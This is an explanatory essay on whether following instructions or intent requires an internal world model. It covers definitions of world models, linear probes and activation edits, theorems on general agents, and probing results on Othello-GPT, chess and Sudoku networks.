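# Does following intent require an internal world model, and can probing show it?

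## What is being asked when we ask whether following intent needs a world model?

Many AI systems now take instructions in ordinary language. An office worker asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting, or someone in a kitchen tells a robot to clear the table. Nearly all of these systems run on neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. No programmer writes the rules that the network ends up following, and it is hard to work them out from the numbers.

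An instruction omits most of what a system needs to know to follow it. "Put the red cup in the left drawer" doesn't specify where the cup is or whether the drawer is open, so the system must get those facts from the situation. Researchers disagree about what has to happen inside a network for it to follow instructions reliably. Some think it has to build an internal model of the situation, a "world model". Others think a large stock of shortcuts, each tied to some surface feature of the training examples, can account for the same behaviour. Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes both views and gives an example of why the difference matters. A network had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle sideways to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would hardly trouble a human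 player, the network's play collapsed.

### What "following intent" covers

Instruction-following means doing what the words of a request specify, in the situation they refer to. Intent alignment means trying to do what the requester wants, which can go beyond or against the literal words. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018, and on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) he called a system intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do".

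Suppose the red cup is full of hot coffee, and the person who wants it in the drawer has not noticed. A robot that tips it in has followed the instruction but ruined the drawer. A robot that stops to ask has served the person better, though the cup is still on the counter. A robot can also try to do what its owner wants and fail to follow the instruction, for example by picking up the orange cup in dim light. Following an instruction and following intent both depend on the situation, since a robot cannot act on the owner's wish for a dry drawer unless something in the robot registers that the cup is full. Following an instruction is easier to test, because an observer can check whether the red cup is in the left drawer. There is no such simple measure of whether the robot is "trying" to do what the person "wants".

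### Two things called a world model

The term "world model" is even less settled. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found that researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict. Two easily confused meanings matter for the red cup. A situation representation is an internal encoding of how things currently stand, such as the cup being on the counter and the left drawer being closed. A predictive world model is an internal encoding of how the situation changes when the system acts, for example that pulling the handle leaves the drawer open.

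Researchers who look inside trained networks often use "world model" to mean a situation representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explicitly choose this meaning in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a network that drives a robot vacuum cleaner from a camera image. Its world model would be the robot's position on a simplified floor plan of the living room, which need not include where the robot would end up after a left turn.

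Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) tend to define a world model by prediction. Two surveys, *World Models* (2026) and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), base their definitions on the step from a current state s and an action a to the next state s′. Such a model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of s′ given s and a.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu still distinguishes the encoder, which condenses what the system has observed and done so far into an internal summary, from the dynamics model, which predicts the next summary from the present one and an action. The encoder alone does not specify how the environment evolves. *A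 Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also separates state from dynamics. A predictive model usually builds on a situation representation, though Zhu also describes models that predict the next camera image directly from earlier images and actions.

*Language Models as World Models*, a lecture by Andreas (2024), treats the difference between a situation representation and a predictive world model as one of degree. A printed map of the solar system shows sizes and distances. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show when the next eclipse will come. Only a full physical simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places. The map is a situation representation, while the orrery and the simulation are both predictive world models, though the simulation can predict more.

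The distinction matters because a system can have one kind of model without the other. The Shanghai team points out that a system can generate plausible futures while getting the hidden state of the present wrong, and argues that for physical tasks, identifying the present situation should come first. A finding about one kind of model therefore does not carry over to the other. *Agentic World Modeling* similarly warns that papers can report strong progress under one reading of "world model" and remain impossible to compare with papers that use another.

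### The red cup and the left drawer

A system must determine at least four things to carry out the example instruction. If the kitchen never changed, the system could follow a fixed routine instead of determining most of them.

| What the system must settle | Habit that would do in an unchanging kitchen | Change that defeats the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Which object and which drawer the words name | None, unless this is the only instruction anyone ever gives | Someone asks for the blue cup, or the right drawer |
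| Where the red cup is | Reach for the usual spot | Someone moves the cup |
| Whether the drawer is open | Always pull the handle first | The drawer is already open |
| What opening the drawer does | Pull, then place the cup | The drawer is latched, or the cup stands in its path |

Each new kind of variation in a task rules out some simple strategies but not others. If the instructions vary but the kitchen never changes, a system can use a look-up table that stores one sequence of movements for each instruction. It has to process the words, but it doesn't need any information about the kitchen. The stored movements fail once people start moving the red cup, though a crude rule may still work. A hand that steers towards the largest red patch in the camera image will find the cup almost anywhere on the counter, until someone leaves a red bowl out or puts the cup behind the kettle.

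The last row of the table differs from the two above it because it concerns something that has not happened yet. The rule "If the drawer is closed, pull the handle, then place the cup" depends on a situation representation but involves no prediction, and it works in every kitchen where pulling a handle opens the drawer. Prediction becomes useful when the effect of pulling depends on details, but it need not include every detail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a representation good enough to decide whether a drawer opens can leave out the drawer's texture but must keep the possibility that it is latched.

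Habits could still account for success with the latched drawer and the cup in the way. Training could cover both cases, and the system could store a rule for each ("if the cup stands in front of the drawer, move it aside first"). For any fixed list of cases, enough rules would make the system behave like one that predicts. This explanation weakens as the range of instructions and kitchens grows, and the system could handle a combination that training never covered only if its rules happened to extend to it. Whether a system needs a world model therefore depends on how much variety it has to handle, so a test in a single tidy kitchen can hardly settle the question.

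### Looking inside a network

Some systems include a predictive model as a separate component, so its presence is clear from the design. Many systems have no such component. In robotics, for instance, engineers often train a policy, a rule that maps the robot's observations and its task to an action, by having it copy human demonstrations. Zhu explains that this method does not explicitly model how the environment responds, although choosing good actions may require the network to capture some of that implicitly. Finding out whether it does means examining the network's internals.

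A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. Images of an open drawer and a closed drawer produce different activations, so if the network represents the state of the drawer, we would look for that representation in the activations.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear version, which uses only a weighted sum:

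prediction = softmax(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer. W is a grid of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b adds one number to each answer's score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the scores are 2 for "open" and 0 for "closed". Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives about 88 percent for "open" and 12 percent for "closed". To train the probe, the researcher runs the network on many scenes with known answers and adjusts W and b until the probabilities fit those answers, leaving the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

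The relevant score is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on scenes that the researcher kept out of the probe's training. Testing on new scenes matters because a single layer can contain a great many activations (a few million in the early layers of one image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined), and a probe with that many inputs can fit its training scenes by coincidence. Held-out accuracy also needs a baseline. If the drawer is closed in nine out of ten test scenes, a probe that always answers "closed" scores 90 percent without using the activations at all.

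Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. Andreas notes that if it were a deep network, its success might only show that the probe had learned to work out the situation itself. Because a linear probe is simple, it measures how easily the information in a layer can be used. The camera image already contains whatever the robot can see of the drawer, and no layer that works from the image alone can contain more information about the drawer than the image did. But the layers can put that information into a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of raw computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

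A probe can show that information is decodable from a network, but this does not imply that the network uses it. Probing is also limited, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes, because the researcher has to choose in advance which property to look for. A probe for "drawer open" will not reveal that a network sorts drawers by a different distinction that nobody thought to test.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can decode, researchers edit the activations during a computation and check whether behaviour changes as the edited content predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of this intervention, which replaces the activations x with x + αv, where v is a direction in activation space and α sets the strength of the edit. The weights of a trained probe can supply the direction. For example, when a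 robot is about to place a cup in an open drawer, researchers could edit the activations until the probe classifies the drawer as closed. If the robot's policy relies on that encoding, the arm should now reach for the handle before placing the cup.

Neither outcome is conclusive. A successful edit is evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues caution that one edit can alter several features, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use. If the arm's behaviour does not change, the edit may have missed part of the encoding. Li and colleagues observe that some networks may read and write the same information at several layers, in which case an edit has to change more than one layer to work.

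### One question or four

With these terms in place, the question whether following intent needs a world model separates into four, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Is a world model necessary in principle? This is a matter for mathematics: whether any system that meets a stated standard of competence must contain one, however it came about. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind for predictive models. The look-up table for the frozen kitchen shows why the required range of tasks has to be part of any such result.

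2. Is a world model present in trained networks? Probes supply most of the evidence, and it matters which kind of model they look for. Decoding the position of the cup says nothing about whether the network encodes what pulling the handle would do.

3. Does the network use it? Interventions bear on this, and Li and colleagues have proposed formal criteria for when the word "use" is justified. A network could have a perfectly decodable encoding of the drawer and still choose its movements by habit.

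4. Does using it suffice for doing what was asked? Only behaviour can show this, preferably in scenes that differ from those in training. A robot might encode the positions of both cups, use those positions to guide its hand, and still close its fingers on the blue one because the blue cup was the usual target in training. And if it does pick up the red cup and put it in the left drawer, the owner may still find coffee in there.

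## Must an agent that can carry out many instructions contain a model of its world?

Attempts to prove that competent behaviour requires an internal model began in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators that respond to a system's state to keep its outcomes steady, as a control tower does for the traffic around an airport. They measured steadiness by entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome never varies. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. From this they drew the conclusion in their title, and added that a brain must model its surroundings to regulate them successfully and efficiently.

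Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than that, because by "model" they mean any fixed rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. Wentworth points out in his 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies the state it receives would qualify. So would a regulator that gives the same response to every state, as *General agents contain world models* notes. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex.

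The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite side in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an inner copy. For example, a robot hand guided by a camera throughout its reach for a cup doesn't have to store the cup's position, and if someone moves the cup, the hand follows. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares Brooks's title, quotes his later remark that critics often faulted the paper for advocating no representation at all. It also quotes him describing traditional AI as assuming an objective model of the world, in which the system identifies separate objects and tracks them over time. Robots trained without any explicit model have since become versatile, which counts in Brooks's favour.

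### What counts as a capable agent

Conant and Ashby studied a regulator with a single job, while Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must contain if it can achieve a large family of goals. Their environment is a controlled Markov process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The sets are finite, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The probabilities never change; a separate 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt deals with agents that adapt to changed conditions. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

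The simplest goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal combines these sub-goals in sequence, as alternatives, or both. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "open the left drawer, then put the red cup in it, then close it" has depth 3. In the paper's own example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

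Richens and colleagues count instruction-following among the behaviours they cover. But their agent receives its goal as a logical formula, so the agent never has to work out which object "the red cup" refers to, or whether the cup's owner would still want it in the drawer after noticing the coffee. Their result concerns what an agent needs to act on a goal that is already specified.

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent:

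chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

If the best possible agent would get the cup into the drawer 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must manage at least 60 percent. The same δ has to hold for every composite goal up to depth n. Theorem 1 then states that, for n greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

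This holds however the agent came about and whatever its architecture. Together, the estimates form a predictive world model.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling the handle opens the left drawer with probability P and that the drawer otherwise sticks. An experimenter who does not know P gives a robot a goal with two alternatives:

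- Nod, then pull the handle of the closed drawer on ten occasions, with the drawer opening at most k times.
- Wave, then pull the handle of the closed drawer on ten occasions, with the drawer opening more than k times.

After the nod or wave, the robot can only keep returning to the closed drawer and pulling, and each pull works with probability P. So the only decision that matters is the first movement, and the better choice depends on P. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. If P is 0.7, the chances around the middle of the range are as follows:

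| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first movement | First movements allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wave | Wave |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wave | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Nod | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Nod | Nod |

The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes where the robot switches from waving to nodding. The best possible agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one, so it can switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter repeats the procedure for each combination of state, action and outcome to estimate all the transition probabilities.

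Each pull takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the closed drawer and pulling the handle and one for the outcome. Ten pulls, plus one sub-goal for the nod or wave, make a goal of depth 21. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only about n goals like these.

### How accurate the model has to be

The bound has the same form as the formula behind the margin of error in an opinion poll. In t pulls, the share that succeed typically differs from P by about √(P(1 − P)/t). A goal of depth n allows (n − 1)/2 pulls, and substituting this for t gives the bound for a perfect agent. A failure rate above zero widens the bound.

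If a drawer opens half the time (P = 0.5), the permitted error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is √(0.5/50) = 0.10, so the estimate of P must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising δ to 0.5 increases the permitted error only to 0.14. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still have a model accurate to 0.10 if it maintains that relative success rate up to depth 501.

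For rare events, the permitted error can be larger than the probability being estimated. If the handle comes off once in a hundred pulls (P = 0.01), then with n = 51 and δ = 0 the permitted error is 0.02, twice the true probability. There is a 78 percent chance that the handle survives all 25 pulls, so the best agent picks "at most k breakages" for every k, including zero. An agent with no information about handles breaking would make the same choices, and any breakage rate below about 2.7 percent leads to identical behaviour on these goals. The agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned about some accidents that matter a great deal to its owner.

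Very long goals are also usually less informative than the bound suggests, because few imperfect agents can keep δ fixed as goals get longer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed that failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. If an agent's success relative to the best possible agent drops by a compounding 1 percent with each sub-goal, the permitted error at P = 0.5 falls to about 0.12 at around a hundred sub-goals, and longer goals do not reduce it further.

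Lu and colleagues conclude that guarantees should cover one transition at a time. A web-browsing agent might be reliable at logging in, a step the whole purchase depends on, and still have a badly wrong model of pages it never needs. For a transition that passes their test, with δ below one half, the error is at most a term that shrinks as 1/n plus a term roughly proportional to δ. But their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so the tester must already know the part of the world being tested.

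Richens and colleagues tested agents that fall short of the theorem's standard. They generated a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. Every agent failed some goals outright, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still worked. The average error was 0.171 for the least-trained agents queried with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the best-trained agents queried with the deepest goals. The error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 percent.

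This is good evidence that the extraction procedure works even when an agent's competence is uneven. But these agents were model-based by design, so the result is not evidence that training without a model produces one. Each agent estimated transition probabilities from its exploration and planned with them, and the procedure recovered that model from the agent's choices alone.

### Instructions that need no model

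The bound in Theorem 1 is undefined at depth 1 because it divides by n − 1. Theorem 2 covers one kind of depth-1 goal, in which the agent only needs the next state to fall within some set. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent pursuing only such goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

An agent with an immediate goal only has to pick the action most likely to work. If pulling opens the drawer more often than pushing, the agent should pull, whether pulling works 90 percent of the time or 9 percent. The formal proof considers a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any set of probabilities.

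A ranking of actions is enough for some everyday instructions, such as "stop", "let go", or "press the button" when the robot's finger is already on it. Theorem 2 removes only the need for a predictive model. The robot may still need a situation representation, since the right movement for "let go" depends on what the hand is holding.

Carrying out "Put the red cup in the left drawer" takes many movements, but an instruction's depth is its number of sub-goals. Written as "eventually, the red cup is in the left drawer", this instruction has depth 1 and no deadline. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so a robot that moved its joints at random would eventually get the cup into the drawer and count as following the instruction perfectly. The same assumption implies that a smashed cup can always become whole again. An owner may want the cup put away before dinner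 and unbroken, but the formal goal includes neither requirement.

Dividing the instruction into steps helps little. For a perfect agent at depth 3, with P = 0.5, the permitted error is 0.5, which rules out no value. At depth 11 it is still 0.22. Household instructions may well require prediction in practice, especially when they involve deadlines and irreversible mistakes, but Theorem 1 does not prove this. Its error bound becomes informative for agents that remain competent over dozens of sub-goals.

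### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomizes and that it observes the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, a robot could toss a coin to decide between nodding and waving. Exactly one of the two alternatives comes true in any run of pulls, so this robot succeeds half the time whatever k is. That is at least half as good as the best agent, but the experimenter can learn nothing about P from its choices. When the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap between the two is large, and the experimenter can find the switch by seeing which movement the robot makes more often. The guarantee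 is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5, 25 pulls and δ = 0, the permitted error is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the logical language, "at most seven openings in ten pulls" is a list of 968 alternatives, one for each acceptable order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that for deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "the drawer opens three times in a row" or "the drawer sticks five times in a row". This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents because it assumes a less unusual competence.

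The extension to hidden states is less reassuring than it sounds, because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Only the agent's first movement, the nod or wave, depends on P. After that it can succeed by acting at random, because with no deadline it will keep returning to the closed drawer and pulling the handle without ever recognizing it. Cifuentes acknowledges this and adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

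The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If a goal refers to what the agent observes, an agent that observes the same thing in every state can be optimal without any information about P. This matters for training because a process that scores camera images rewards the robot for making the drawer look right, while a person's instruction is about the actual drawer.

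In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that a tester can reset the environment, recreate the same history of observations and query the agent again. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe after each action. Approximate resets add only a small, bounded error. This partially observed setting is closer to that of a robot with a camera, though a tester can reset a simulator far more easily than a real kitchen.

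### Would a lookup table pass?

Theorem 1 applies to any policy that performs well enough, including a lookup table with an action for every combination of situation and goal.

A table for a single goal could not hold much of a model. In the experimental environment, a rule that assigns one of 5 actions to each of 20 states can carry at most 46 bits of information, while describing the transitions takes up to 400 separate numbers. A table for many goals can hold more. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so recording the first movement for 25 values of k in each case would take 50,000 entries, which would easily fit on a phone. No entry contains a probability, but an experimenter can get P by comparing entries to find the value of k at which the first movement changes. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although it never predicts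 anything.

The theorem establishes that whoever fills in the table must get the information about P from somewhere. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. A robot built on Brooks's principles could also pass, with the information spread through its reflexes and no explicit representation of the kitchen. Brooks's 1991 argument was about mechanism, so a proof about information leaves much of it intact.

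The usual reply is that real systems do not have enough memory to store the table. By Cifuentes's formula, the experimental environment has roughly 2^10,200 goals of depth 51 with only two alternatives, far more than any memory could list. The essay *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* similarly argues that an infinite table could imitate an agent, but that limited memory rules this out in practice. For systems that face varied instructions, the argument plausibly shows that they must compress, and a reusable model of the environment is an efficient way to do so. But it does not show that the result of compression has separate, recognizable parts for the drawer, the cup and the effect of pulling.

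The table also shows that the theorem implies little about probing. Richens and colleagues observe that a network's policy is computed from its activations, so the activations must encode whatever the policy encodes. But their procedure compares the agent's choices across many goals, and no single run has to contain P. Given one goal, the table retrieves only "nod". A network could work in a similar way, and a probe trained to read P from its activations would then fail even though the theorem applies. Conversely, they note that an agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices don't reveal the model. A probe could then succeed where the extraction procedure fails.

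The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan, as the paper acknowledges. Testing for use normally requires intervening on activations, a method Richens and colleagues suspect of circular reasoning. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain", the word used in the later title, describes the result more accurately.

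Theorem 1 is also silent on situation representations, because its agent receives the complete state as an input at every step. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, does address them. Suppose a robot looks around the kitchen, the lights go out, and only then does someone give it an instruction. It has to act on whatever it stored. If it stored too little, some instruction will catch it out. Wentworth proves that the memory must amount to a probability distribution over the possible states of the kitchen, given what the robot saw, under four conditions:

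- The robot makes the best possible decision for every instruction.
- Information arrives in stages, so that the robot has to carry some of it forward.
- The robot stores as little as it can without losing performance.
- The possible instructions are varied enough that any difference between two such distributions would change the best action for at least one instruction.

The third condition excludes the lookup table and any other store of superfluous detail. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which nothing in the agent's input identifies its environment. The agent has only its history of observations and actions to go on, so any information about how that environment works has to be in its memory.

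Trained networks meet Wentworth's conditions only loosely. They make mistakes, and ordinary training doesn't force them to store only the minimum. Whether an agent needs to remember also depends on the task. A robot that must find the cup after someone has shut the cupboard door has to retain the cup's location in some form. If the cup stays in the camera's view, the robot can look again, as Brooks recommended.

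## What has probing found in models trained on board games and puzzles?

A network that reads only the moves of a board game never sees the board, much as the robot can't see inside the closed cupboard. It can use the positions of the pieces only if it works them out from the moves. Games also suit probing because a short program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves, which gives researchers correct answers for training and testing their probes.

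*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) prompted language models in a suitable chess notation and used their outputs to check how well they tracked the board. The study that popularized probing for this question used a simpler game and examined the model's activations.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but the list of moves (E3, D3, C5 and so on) doesn't record these changes.

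Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer for each move. Each move is entered as one of 60 symbols, one for each square that players can fill, and nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid. The training data were 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A version trained on the roughly 140,000 available human championship games had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

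Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorized games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so leaving out every game that began with C5 removed a quarter of the game tree. They trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games, and its error rate on sequences it had never seen was only 0.02 percent. Memorizing games cannot explain this result, although more general shortcuts might.

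They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to report whether the square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 percent. These are the lowest error rates that the probes reached in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (random weights) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

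The nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ max(0, W₂x)). It takes many weighted sums of the activations x, sets the negative ones to zero and passes the results to an ordinary linear probe. This extra step brought the error rate down to 1.7 percent on the trained network but left it at about 26 percent on the untrained one.

Mitchell was not convinced at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activations might hold only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself. The same probe failed on the untrained network, which is evidence against this explanation but not conclusive, because training might have made the list of moves easier for the probe to use without computing the board.

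### Changing one disc

Since decoding the board does not show that the network uses it, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They held a trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board. The derivative ∂L/∂x shows how L changes when each activation increases slightly, and α sets the step size. A few such steps can change the probe's output for a disc at E6, for example, from white to black. Later layers can restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit in successive layers. Editing every layer from the fourth to the last worked best.

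Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. The researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no sequence of legal moves can produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned in training what to do on those particular boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on an encoding of individual squares.

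### Choosing what to look for

The earlier linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each square was "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" or empty. Linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 percent for black, white and empty. A probe that could tell filled squares from empty ones but guessed the colours would score about 76 percent, so the earlier linear probes had found little beyond which squares were filled.

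Whether a linear probe works can depend on whether discs are labelled by colour or as "mine" and "yours". Suppose the activations contain one number that is +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another that is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only add its weighted inputs, so no choice of weights will give it the colour, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product. Coding discs as "mine" or "yours" also suits the task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

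The new coding made editing easier too. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method, and erasing one left 0.02. This also weakens Mitchell's original objection, since a linear probe is too simple to work out the board from a list of moves. She writes that she and her collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

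*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replicated the probe results, with accuracy rising from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in later ones, and found that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. The high accuracy after one layer could partly reflect squares that can be guessed without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the probes with a baseline that records who played on each square and how long ago, but never changes a disc's colour. Compared with that baseline, the evidence for a world model is strongest when discs are coded as "mine" or "yours".

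Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and Sudoku provides another example. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It then completed 97.5 percent of new grids correctly. They first trained a linear probe for each of the 81 cells to identify its digit, and accuracy levelled off at about 80 percent. But the rules of Sudoku apply to groups of cells, since no digit may appear twice in a row, column or 3×3 box. So they trained 243 linear probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 groups, to detect whether the digit was already there. These probes made no mistakes in the middle layers.

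Perfect accuracy is less impressive here than it would be in Othello, because the clues in a Sudoku never change. Whether a row contains a 7 follows from adding up the clues that put a 7 in that row. The contents of each cell are just as easy to get from the clues, but the network preserves them less well, so it seems to have kept the information its next placement depends on.

Interventions support this. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activations just before it placed a digit, to encode that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. This changed the network's first choice in about 99 percent of cases. When they edited the third or fourth layer, the new choice was still valid on the original puzzle about three-quarters of the time, so the edit had not just disrupted the computation.

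When a probe fails to find information in a robot's policy, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, the policy might encode a cup's position relative to the robot's hand, and a linear probe for the cup's position on a floor plan could miss it.

### Other games and other networks

Othello-GPT learned from random moves in a simple game, whereas Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict transcripts of real chess games one character at a time. Linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations, and editing the encoded board changed its moves. The network also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict their next moves. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations raised its win rate up to 2.6 times.

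In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much larger ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic data set, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

Yuan and Søgaard then compared the networks with each other instead of using probes. For each pair, they found the linear map that best aligned one network's activations with the other's, then measured how well they matched by cosine similarity (1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated). The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it looks weaker. The networks they compared had trained on only 20,000 games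 and made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time on synthetic games. Two networks can also agree without either encoding the board correctly, and Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations in this comparison to test what the networks use.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) made a better controlled comparison by training a single network on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different symbols for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. Rotation inflates such scores, but shuffled probes reached only 0.68. When the researchers rotated the activations partway through the computation, the network made correct predictions in one set of symbols from moves entered in the other. So the encoding of the board does not depend on the particular symbols in the input.

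### Is it a board or a bag of rules?

The main objection concerns how the network computes its board. Mitchell recounts that student researchers reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron (a single unit within a layer) responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules must correct it. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by accumulating special devices. She points out that such a bag of rules could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

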